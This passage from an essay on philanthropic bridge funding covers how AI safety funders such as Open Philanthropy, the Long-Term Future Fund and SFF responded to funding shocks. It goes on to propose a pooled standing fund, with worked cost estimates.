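That year, the Spencer Foundation and several partners also offered up to $25,000 to education researchers whose US National Science Foundation grants had ended early. That amount can keep a doctoral student working for some months but is too small to replace a laboratory's grant.

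### What a rescue depends on

A rescue is easier when the rescuers haven't lost money too. Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger, partly because Meta's share price fell. It still recommended more than $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021. A funder that spends a small part of its fortune each year can pay for a rescue out of capital even in a bad year, since an extra $50 million is only 1% of a $5 billion fortune. Such a funder will be more cautious if it expects its assets to keep falling.

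Smaller funders have less bridge money to offer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety, got about 45% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. After FTX collapsed, it raised its bar so much that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in 2023. By July 2023 it had about $1 million left, enough for one more month of grants at its recent rate. If AI shares crash, funders that depend on them could all be in this position at once.

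Funders that provide bridge money also tend to help groups they already know. Even during the pause, Open Philanthropy promised to prevent damaging disruptions to its "core grantees". This was sensible because it could judge their work without a new investigation, but applicants it didn't know had to wait, even if their projects were equally good. SFF could pay only charities and projects with a charitable host, so its quick grants were of little use to independent researchers.

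If funders rescue only groups that are about to close, they discourage saving. A group that spent everything on research gets another six months of funding, while one that saved has to use its reserves first. Open Philanthropy reduced this problem by letting grantees with plenty of runway apply. A funder could go further and cover one month of expenses for every month of reserves a group held before the crisis, up to six, with a minimum of two so that new groups aren't left out.

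Bridge funding needs an end date, because without one it can become permanent support for a project that would never have won a normal grant. The agreement should specify when the last payment comes and when the funder will decide whether to continue. If the funder decides not to, it should tell the team at least two months before the money ends.

### A standing fund

Before any funder fails, groups could register each year, submitting their accounts and a plan for running on a minimal budget, and funders could agree on how large a bridge grant would be and how long it would last. The fund could then pay within days of a collapse, without first having to find reviewers and write rules.

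Pooling also takes less money than separate reserves. Suppose 40 groups each cost $150,000 a month to run, and each has a 10% chance a year of losing its main funder. Six months of reserves for every group would take $36 million. If the losses are independent, a shared fund of $7.2 million, enough for eight six-month bridges, would be sufficient in about 98% of years. If keeping money in safe assets lowers returns by three percentage points a year, the lost returns would be $216,000 a year for the shared fund and $1.08 million for the separate reserves.

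The advantage disappears if one funder supports all 40 groups and fails. The shared fund could then pay for eight of them, or for all 40 for about five weeks. It works best against withdrawals that affect one or two groups at a time, such as Good Ventures' exits. Each group still needs its own savings for a crash.

SFF's quick grants are the closest thing AI safety has to a standing fund. According to SFF, they grew from an initial $4 million to about $10 million, with some twenty grantors, called Speculators. By February 2025 they had reached about $20 million. A grant can arrive as little as a week after the request, though SFF promises no fixed time. To discourage careless choices, SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget according to how their grants are rated in its next funding round. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and gives away $50,000. The grant is rated highly, which adds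 $99,000 to her budget and leaves her with $249,000 for next time.

But all the money comes from Tallinn, so the fund depends on his willingness and ability to give. SFF describes a Speculator's budget as an entry in a spreadsheet, and its commitments aren't binding. Applicants also need a Speculator's grant to be sure that SFF's main round will consider them, so a crisis could come just after the Speculators had spent most of their budgets on ordinary applications. A bridge fund would avoid most of these weaknesses if it were held in a separate trust, had donors in unrelated industries, and couldn't be spent on ordinary applications.
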